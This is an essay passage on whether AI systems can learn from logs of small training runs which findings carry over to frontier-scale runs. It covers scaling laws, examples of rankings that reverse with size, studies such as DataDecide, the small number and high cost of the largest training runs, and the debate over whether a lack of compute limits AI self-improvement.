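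Other findings carry over better. Some hold at every size, so a system can learn them from small runs without accounting for scale. Others change steadily with size, and a system can learn them by comparing runs of several sizes and modeling the trend. But no number of small runs will reveal an effect that appears only in large models.

### How a ranking can reverse

Researchers predict large runs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of smaller runs. If a developer always divides a compute budget C well between model size and text, the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used simplifies to:

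L = E + k × C^(−b)

L is the model's prediction error, or loss, and E is the part that no amount of compute removes. The rest is the reducible loss, and b determines how fast it falls as compute increases. With the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, b is about 0.18, so ten times as much compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

Now suppose two training methods have these reducible losses, with C measured in multiples of the smallest run:

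- Method A: 4.0 × C^(−0.05)
- Method B: 4.4 × C^(−0.06)

B starts 10 per cent behind but improves faster. The two are equal when C^0.01 = 4.4/4.0 = 1.1, so C = 1.1^100, or about 14,000.

| Compute | Loss with A | Loss with B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 10 per cent worse |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.34 | 5 per cent worse |
| 10,000 | 2.524 | 2.532 | 0.3 per cent worse |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1.92 | 4 per cent better |
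| 100 million | 1.59 | 1.46 | 9 per cent better |

A developer who had chosen A would need 2.4 times as much compute to match B at a million times the scale of the smallest run, and 5.9 times as much at 100 million times.

If a log contains a million comparisons of A and B, all with C below 1,000, A wins all of them apart from flukes. A system that learns only which method won will recommend A for runs of any size, and a million more comparisons like these will make it more confident. If the system also learns how far A was ahead, it can detect that the lead halves between C = 1 and C = 100, and estimate the value of C at which it disappears.

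That estimate is very sensitive to noise. If chance lowers B's measured loss at C = 100 by 1 per cent, a line through the measurements at C = 1 and C = 100 puts the crossing at about 2,500 instead of 14,000. If chance raises it by 1 per cent, the crossing moves to about 190,000. More small runs help by averaging out the noise, but a few runs at C = 5,000 would help more.

### Choices that small runs usually get right

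In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often experiments on small models identify the better training data for a larger one. They prepared 25 text datasets that differed in their sources, in how duplicates were handled and in how strictly poor pages were filtered out. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in total. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one whose small models scored better on ten multiple-choice tests also gave better scores at the largest size.

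Models of 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two text sets would produce the better billion-parameter model for about 80 per cent of the pairs. Each small model needs only about 2 per cent of the compute of a billion-parameter one. About 60 of the 300 predictions were wrong, though many of these were probably for text sets of nearly equal quality, where choosing the worse one makes little difference. Noise also accounts for some of the errors. The scores of identical billion-parameter runs varied on most tests, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points for some text sets.

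Only a method that follows the trend can predict a reversal, so the researchers also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws across several sizes. None led to better choices for the same compute than ranking the text sets at a single size. The fitted trends crossed often, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise, as in the example of A and B.

Some tests were much easier to predict than others. Small models gave a reliable ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, almost no run below full size was informative. The scoring method also mattered. A small model may fail every programming problem, yet give the correct solution a higher probability after training on better text. When the researchers measured that probability instead of counting correct answers,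 small models became useful for choosing data for programming, but not for two mathematics tests.

The whole project used about 820,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $2 million at $2.50 an hour. Its largest models were still about 5,000 times smaller than the leading ones, which Patel estimates have 5 trillion parameters.

Small runs are also good for choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. A 2021 method called μTransfer rescales a network's starting values and learning rates according to its width. According to *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026), this lets developers reuse a narrow network's settings in a wide one without tuning them again.

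Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a formula to them. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) did this for models of 130 to 520 million parameters, with four different amounts of text for each. They used the formula to choose settings for a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Its loss was within 0.003 of the best they found in a full search at that size.

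Settings transferred from small networks to larger ones can work well without being exactly right. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that with Muon, a recent training method, the best learning rate shifts more as networks get wider. But the loss depends so little on the exact rate that the transferred rate still works almost as well as the best one.

Scaling laws can also predict the loss itself at far more compute than was used to fit them. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models trained on particle physics data. The law predicted the losses of five later models to within 1 per cent, although the largest used 113 times as much compute as any run used in the fit. In reinforcement learning, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that a curve extrapolated from the early part of a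 run closely matched the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

An error of 1 per cent can be larger than the difference between two methods, as it is for A and B at C = 10,000. Magnusson and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research, which had mostly shown that scaling laws accurately predicted the results of a few large models. Nobody had trained the large models that developers decided against, so it was unclear whether those decisions were right.

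### Advantages that shrink and advantages that grow

Language model developers have long used AdamW as their optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters at each training step. Many papers have proposed replacements and reported that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues tested ten of these against AdamW on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and tuned each one carefully.

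Much of the reported advantage of alternatives to AdamW came from unfair comparisons. In one widely used setup, changing only the learning rate made AdamW twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the best alternatives, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

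The ranking of optimizers changed with the amount of training text as well as with model size. Muon was best at one to four times the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, but Soap and Kron did better at eight times. Large runs often differ from small ones in several ways at once, so a log of experiments that vary only model size may give a misleading trend.

Other researchers had found that Muon remained twice as fast as AdamW from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) may explain why these results differ. It finds that optimizers like Muon keep their advantage in larger models only if the developer adjusts their settings correctly for the model's size. If so, a shrinking advantage may be due to poorly adjusted settings rather than the optimizer itself. The developers of Kimi K2,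 a large Chinese model, chose a version of Muon, which is some evidence that it works at scale, although they may not have compared it with a well-tuned AdamW at full size.

An advantage can also grow with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain that estimate. They removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

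They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, using models of about 2 to 30 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extrapolated both trends, the factor was about 77 at 2017 compute budgets and in the hundreds at 2023 budgets.

By contrast, removing four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed how fast its loss fell with compute, so these improvements were worth about the same at every size. Most of the findings in this history would therefore have transferred well from small runs. But the switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text became more valuable with scale. Together they account for 88 per cent of the efficiency gain that the researchers could reconstruct,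 counting each doubling equally. A system could therefore learn from small runs what hundreds of small improvements are usually worth and still badly underrate the most important one.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation from tiny models, which is the kind of step in question. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that researchers know much more about tuning transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Using data on published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* had reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in how fast the loss falls had contributed very little.

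*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to do ever larger runs and looked for such algorithms. In that case the pattern reflects what they searched for, and researchers with a fixed amount of compute might find more ideas that work at small sizes.

Rankings can even reverse between two small models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studies how often to repeat scarce training text, the problem facing the researcher with too little Zulu text. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repeats than with 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 repeats gave a loss 0.139 lower than 36 did. That difference is nearly fifty times the error in the settings that Wen, Hall and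 colleagues predicted for their 1.2-billion-parameter model.

### How much is due to poor tuning

Some reversals may come from careless small experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are more informative than their reputation suggests. They trained models with between 4 and 268 million parameters on many random combinations of settings, and found that the small ones were much more sensitive to the settings. About 8 per cent of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million.

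If a researcher tries four random combinations of settings at each model size, the chance that at least one comes close to the best is 28 per cent for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger. So if the researcher compares two methods on the smaller model, one may win only because it got luckier settings.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues couldn't see a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per model size. The law was visible with 64, and with 256 it accurately predicted the performance of models several times larger than those used to fit it. This is good news for training on logs, because small runs take little compute. By their count, 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters take as much compute as one run with a billion. But many existing logs may be less useful than their size suggests, since few researchers tune small models this thoroughly.

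They tested their approach on a question that had taken researchers nearly three years to settle: whether a transformer should normalise (rescale) its signals before or after each main processing step. They trained about 1,500 small models, using roughly as much compute as five training runs of a billion-parameter model. Normalising before each step performed better, which matches modern practice.

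The answer was less clear when the researchers extended the curves beyond the sizes they had tested. Normalising first stayed ahead if they assumed that both designs have the same irreducible loss, E, but normalising afterwards eventually seemed to overtake it if they let E differ. Estimates of E from small runs vary so much that the researchers couldn't use the data to choose between these extrapolations. They therefore also gave weight to how much harder normalising afterwards had been to tune at every size, which was sensible but required judgment. They also knew the accepted answer before they started.

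Lourie, Cho and colleagues recommend their approach only for changes to the model, not to its training data. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal, so a researcher can compare them by loss alone. This doesn't work when the training data differ. In a study, Patel and a Princeton student attributed more of the recent progress to better data than to better model designs, so small experiments may be least reliable for the kind of change that improves models most.

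*DataDecide* is more encouraging about using small experiments to choose data, but its results may depend on its training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that a slight change in the learning rate can change which data looks best in small runs. It recommends training the small models with very low learning rates, which makes the comparisons more reliable.

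### What small models don't show

A lower loss is useful only if it makes a model better at something. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that, as the loss fell, scores rose predictably on 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest, scores were too noisy to predict, showed no trend, got worse, rose and then fell, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

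Tasks where scores rise sharply only in larger models are the hardest for a system that learns from small runs. If every small model is guessing, better and worse training methods get the same score, and even a million results can't show which is better. Sometimes a finer measure helps, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which helped for programming tasks in *DataDecide*. In other cases, researchers have found no measure that predicts the improvement.

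Some irregular results come from how researchers set up the experiment. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them followed a clearly different pattern there. One seemed to have no trend only because the models were too similar in quality. On one set of questions about conversations, the text used to measure the loss determined which of two training datasets appeared to give better results for the same loss.

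*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a simple formula to show how a better algorithm can be invisible in small runs:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the training compute. If T is 10, algorithms with A = 10 and A = 100 both give a capability of 100. If T is 100, the first gives 1,000 and the second gives 10,000. The better algorithm has no advantage until there is enough compute to use it. The formula is deliberately extreme, but something similar happened when researchers worked out how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size much faster than the amount of text, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two recommendations were about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's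 team had tested, but that the second was 3.7 times as efficient at typical 2023 budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse but would make large ones better. Nobody knows how many there are, because researchers usually test an idea on small models and try it on larger ones only if it does well. A laboratory that tested such an algorithm this way would drop it after the small run. Its log would contain no large run with that algorithm, so an AI system trained on the log would have no way to discover the mistake.

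### Whether a model can learn what transfers

Knowing which small experiments to trust is part of research taste. An experienced researcher may distrust a new optimizer tested against an untuned AdamW, or worry when a method's lead shrinks each time the model gets bigger. An AI system could learn such rules from examples, provided it sees runs of many sizes.

In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) trained a small language model to predict a run's final loss from its settings. They trained it on 3,225 logged runs of models with fewer than 430 million parameters, then tested it on 1,109 runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, which used up to ten times as much compute. Its errors were 30 per cent smaller than those of a Chinchilla formula on one collection of runs and 49 per cent smaller on another.

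The system also used the formula. It learned only how each run differed from the formula's prediction, which made it better at predicting larger models. A standard method based on decision trees extrapolated poorly. On the more varied collection, its errors were a third the size of the formula's for models of familiar sizes, but 35 per cent larger than the formula's for bigger ones.

Zhang, Wen and Ma's system tended to recommend learning rates that were too high for the largest models, probably because high rates suit the small models it had learned from. Similarly, in the invented log, large adjustments always worked because researchers had tried them only on small models. Zhang, Wen and Ma don't expect the system to handle a new type of model or a new dataset without further training, and their logs covered only two datasets.

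A later test suggests that such systems rely heavily on data from runs closely related to the one they are predicting. Zhao and colleagues retrained this system for their test of predicting unfinished runs, and its skill score was 0.79 when the training data included runs from the same set of experiments and 0.28 when it didn't. A frontier-scale run may not have any closely related runs.

A system could also directly estimate how likely a small-scale winner is to win at full size. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a statistical method that does this for programs that recommend products or videos. A probability is more useful than a yes or no because a developer can weigh it against the cost of the larger run.

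To learn from examples when small experiments predict large ones, a system needs many findings that researchers have tested at more than one model size. *DataDecide* compares 25 text sets at 14 model sizes, which gives 27,300 examples of a ranking that held or reversed (300 pairs of text sets times 91 pairs of sizes). These examples probably contain no more than a few dozen independent lessons, because they all come from the same 25 text sets, many of which are variations on each other. A developer would learn more about which findings hold for larger models by testing hundreds of different kinds of change at three or four sizes each.

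A system might learn which rankings survive from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and still be wrong about which survive from 1 billion to 5 trillion. Researchers can test for this at a smaller scale by training the system only on results from models below 100 million parameters, then having it predict which rankings will change by 1 billion. It would need to do better than predicting that whatever wins at small scale will also win at large scale, which none of the eight scaling-law methods in *DataDecide* did.

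The log would also need to include ideas that did badly in small runs. A laboratory could use one in twenty of its larger runs to test one of these ideas, chosen at random. This would use about 5 per cent of the budget for larger runs, but it would show how often a rejected idea catches up at larger scale.

A system may sometimes be able to predict an effect by understanding its cause, before any run shows it. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 copies of a small language model, half of them with a change to the program that took effect only after the first fifth of training. Given a description of the change and the results so far, two leading AI models correctly predicted which run would finish with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. One predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. All the runs were the same size, so this didn't test transfer between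 sizes. But predicting effects that appear only at scale requires the same kind of reasoning, since there are no earlier results to extrapolate from.

### Experiments close to the largest size

The same question comes up in the debate over whether AI could keep improving its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the objection that the experiments that matter may be close in size to the largest training runs, each using, for example, 1 per cent of a laboratory's compute. More efficient algorithms let the laboratory run more experiments of a given quality, but not more experiments of that size.

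The post replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. It also argues that over the past ten years, the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments close to that size has fallen sharply. If progress depended on these near-largest experiments, it should have slowed down, and the post reports no sign that it has.

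The results from Gundlach and colleagues weaken the second reply. If the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, measured progress in algorithms will continue as long as training runs keep growing, even if nobody discovers anything new. Small experiments could therefore have become less useful despite ten years of steady progress. If hardware were fixed, this source of progress would stop, and researchers would depend much more on evidence from small runs.

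However, researchers can discover some improvements, such as the transformer, through small runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, the transformer was already 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. A researcher who saw only those results would have underestimated how much it would matter, but would still have chosen it.

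## How few frontier-scale training runs there are

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models across all companies that probably took at least 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. For decisions about training runs this large, an AI system can't see many more outcomes than people do, because so few exist.

### Counting the largest runs

OpenAI trained eight of the 33 models, Google six and Anthropic five, and nine other developers trained the remaining 14. Another 22 models may have passed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI put only two models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, for which the estimate is speculative.

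Some of these models probably share a training run. Developers first pretrain a model to predict huge amounts of text, then post-train it, partly with reinforcement learning, to do particular kinds of work. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, so o1 and o3 may not have had their own pretraining runs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic pretrained one model and post-trained it three times.

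The count has grown since, but perhaps more slowly than forecasters expected. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. But Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10^26 operations, which includes post-training according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

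A fixed threshold also means less as runs grow. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a record-breaking run is only about a tenth the size of the new record after 17 months. Epoch AI's 2025 projections therefore also count the notable models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The historical median is three a year, and the upward trend implies about seven in 2026. At those rates, the whole world would produce between 30 and 70 in a decade, fewer than the 90 projects in one scientist's career.

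Estimating how many frontier-scale runs one person has seen takes some guesswork. OpenAI's eight models probably came from about six pretraining runs in three years. At two a year, the total would be nine by the end of 2026, and abandoned runs and unreleased models might raise it to 10–15. A senior researcher who joined in 2020 might have followed ten of them closely and had a real say in three or four.

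### What a run costs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The geometric middle of each range gives:

63,000 GPUs × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The cost would be $130 million if every figure were at the low end and $1.2 billion if every figure were at the high end. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of Grok 4, the largest known run (about 5 × 10^26 operations), at around $500 million.

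A million runs at GPT-4.5's price would cost $390 trillion, more than three times what the world economy produces in a year. Even 90 runs would cost $35 billion, or 70 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Laboratories spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

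| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6 per cent |

The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic training text and models that were never released. These shares are rough and measure money rather than computing operations. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

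If OpenAI had spent its other $4.5 billion only on experiments, it could have paid for about 1,150 at a hundredth the size of the GPT-4.5 run, or 115 at a tenth. A laboratory can therefore collect a fair number of outcomes from just below the frontier, but far fewer than a million.

The shortage at the very top is partly a choice. Denain and Wu's method for pricing a run is:

cost = operations / (GPU speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

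A run of 10^26 operations costs about $225 million, assuming chips that perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, 25 per cent utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. That would have paid for 44 such runs, although the company also has to serve its customers. But a laboratory that can afford ten runs of the largest size so far may prefer one run ten times as large, or thousands of small experiments.

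Experiments close to full size have become rarer for ten years, but this may be changing. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, while its yearly compute spending on research and development rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, describes laboratories moving compute from serving customers to training. If budgets keep growing faster than the largest runs, experiments close to full size will become more common.

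### Why one run teaches so little

A new flagship model usually differs from the last one in its size, data, design, optimizer, software and hardware. Suppose a laboratory has made eight large runs and changed 20 things between each run and the next. It has seven differences in results, and 140 changes that could explain them. Even if the same 20 things changed every time and their effects were additive, seven differences couldn't determine 20 effects.

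A successful run is therefore weak evidence about any one choice in it. Suppose a researcher thinks a new optimizer is as likely to help as to harm, and that a run succeeds 80 per cent of the time if it helps and 70 per cent of the time if it harms, because so much else affects the outcome. After one successful run with the optimizer, the probability that it helps rises from 50 to 53 per cent. After eight successes in a row, it is only 74 per cent. If the researcher trained two models that differed only in the optimizer, and such comparisons were right nine times out of ten, one result in the optimizer's favour would raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent. At GPT-4.5's price, the pair would cost $780 million.

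Epoch AI points out that a failed gamble costs many times more in a larger run, so the leading laboratories may keep to recipes they trust. Their logs would then contain few large runs that try something different.

Even a trend across several models can be hard to explain. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Progress in the models' measured capabilities has not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

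Outsiders have much less evidence. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) after OpenAI had published its own, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. A loss curve shows how good each model was, but not what the developers changed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute.

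Laboratories keep secret the details that would help a competitor. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. An AI system trained by one laboratory will therefore learn from that laboratory's large runs and almost no others.

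### When nobody has many examples

By the break-even rule, an AI system that has seen the same number of runs as a person is ahead only if it learns more from each one. Suppose a laboratory has made 12 large runs and a senior researcher has followed ten of them. A model that reads the records of all 12 has only 1.2 times as many examples, so it falls behind if the researcher learns 1.3 times as much from each. If the model had a million small experiments and the researcher had 90 projects, the model would still be ahead if the researcher learned 11,000 times as much from each.

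There are good reasons to think researchers have an advantage over models. People who have lived through a run remember what they expected, which alarming signs turned out to be harmless, and what nearly made them stop, and much of this is never logged. Researchers also change employers, so some have seen how two laboratories handle large runs, while a model can usually read only one laboratory's records. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but work then stalls wherever the model's judgment is worse than theirs.

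A model could conceivably learn more from a training run than the people who supervised it. A person may look at a few dozen charts during a run, while a model could go through every measurement, code change and message. It could compare a strange dip in the loss with every earlier run within minutes, and it might also have learned from thousands of smaller experiments what usually causes such a dip.

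But reading more about the same 12 runs also produces more false leads. Suppose the records contain 10,000 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with success, each as likely to be present as absent in any run. The chance that any given feature perfectly matches which runs went well, or which went badly, is 2/2^12, or 1 in 2,048, so about five of the 10,000 will match by luck. To dismiss them, a model needs a good understanding of what could plausibly affect training, which has to come from smaller experiments, theory or people because the 12 runs can't supply it.

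The next record-breaking run will also be larger than any in the sample. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guesses that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to pretrain Fable 5.0, and that a run the company has put off until January 2027 might use 1.5 × 10^27. If so, its staff and its models will make decisions for a run five times as large as any they have data on.

### What public logs contain

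The best-known public record of a large run is the logbook that Meta released in 2022 with OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Training took two months on 992 GPUs. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, the engineers usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate.

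The logbook also shows why it is hard to learn the effect of a single choice. After a series of failed starts, the team changed several settings at once to match those other companies had published. The next attempt went much better, but nobody could say which change had helped. The team was short of time and had no reason to undo the changes one by one. Someone learning to keep a large run going can find many examples in the logbook, but someone choosing a model's design can learn from only one outcome, described in great detail.

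The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training data, code, logs and many intermediate copies of each model. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, goes further by posting experiments publicly before they start, with the question each one is meant to answer, and keeping the failed ones public. Its records include the reasons for experiments, which most logs omit, so a system could learn from them what researchers expected as well as what happened.

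Marin's largest run of 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model, had repeated jumps in its loss. After other remedies failed, the team added, partway through training, a step that rescales some of the model's internal signals, and the jumps stopped. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a single finished run, though the model might have behaved differently with the step from the start.

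These records come from training runs well below the frontier. The 32-billion-parameter models that both projects released in 2025 took roughly 10^24 operations, hundreds of times fewer than Grok 4, and OPT-175B took even fewer. The records would add independent outcomes to a private log because different people made the choices, but none at the largest scale.

### Getting more from each run

Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different stages of training. From a thousand checkpoints of one run, a system could learn in detail how that run developed and what a healthy run looks like halfway through. But the checkpoints still count as one outcome, because they share every choice the developers made at the start.

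Developers can learn more from a checkpoint if they restart training from it and change one thing. For example, they could repeat the last 5 per cent of a run like GPT-4.5 with different mixtures of text. At about $20 million per repeat, ten different mixtures and an unchanged repeat would cost $215 million, a little over half the price of another full run, and would give ten comparisons at full size. However, all of them would share the quirks of the model they started from, and the method can't test choices that are hard to change midway, such as the number of parameters.

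The OLMo team did something similar on a small scale. It pretrained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens, then ran the final stage three times, with 50 billion tokens in a different order each time, and averaged the results. The three runs together added less than 4 per cent to the training text. Repeating a run also shows how much a result varies by chance, which developers rarely find out for their largest models.

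Another method is to train a series of models of increasing size before the large run. If each is a tenth the size of the next, the smaller runs together cost about 11 per cent as much as the large one. They provide new outcomes, but a developer has to judge whether their lessons hold at full scale. The developer can use them to forecast the large model's performance, then check the forecast against the result. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. A laboratory that wrote down such a forecast before each of its 12 runs would have 12 measured errors, and could learn how far to trust the next forecast. It still wouldn't know which of its choices had caused an error.

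Post-training has been much cheaper to repeat than pretraining. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 illustrates this with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. At those prices, a laboratory could post-train the same model 100 times for the cost of pretraining another. Anthropic's three Sonnet models scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capabilities index, although their pretraining losses were nearly identical. They therefore count as three outcomes for post-training decisions but probably only one for pretraining decisions.

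Measuring pretraining and reinforcement learning separately helps explain a model's success. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scored 149. Someone who saw only the final scores might conclude that OpenAI had made worse pretraining choices for GPT-4.5. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining loss also doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

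Post-training may not stay cheap, though. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would raise a $2 million cost to $200 million in eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year, but a leading model's post-training may now cost as much as its pretraining did. If so, repeating post-training in full would be no easier than repeating pretraining.

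### Better judgment with the same compute

If large experiments are scarce, even perfect research taste may speed up progress only so much. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines this with a formula that economists use for production:

Y = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and K is the compute for experiments, all equal to 1 today. ρ describes how well thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, unlimited thinking can't raise Y above 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, a figure based on American manufacturing, the limit is about six times today's speed. With ρ = −0.2, it is 32 times today's speed.

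According to the post, figures from factories may not apply to AI research because they measure the effect of hiring more workers, not better ones. It cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. Their median guess was six times as fast, which would already reach the limit for ρ = −0.4. The post's estimate is that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and it gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that algorithms will become 100,000 times as efficient in under a year without more hardware.

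A commenter objects that the formula assumes thinking and compute start out balanced, although its result depends on which is scarcer to begin with. If one slow researcher had all of today's compute, starting the calculation from that researcher's output would give the absurd result that billions of brilliant colleagues could make research only a few times faster.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree on much the same point. In the November debate hosted by Patel, Erdil said they differed mainly on how far AI could improve itself with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect improvement by many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated. If that happens, a model might learn at least as much from a dozen large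 runs as the people who ran them. Until then, a laboratory has little reason to trust a model's judgment about its largest run just because the model has seen a million small ones.
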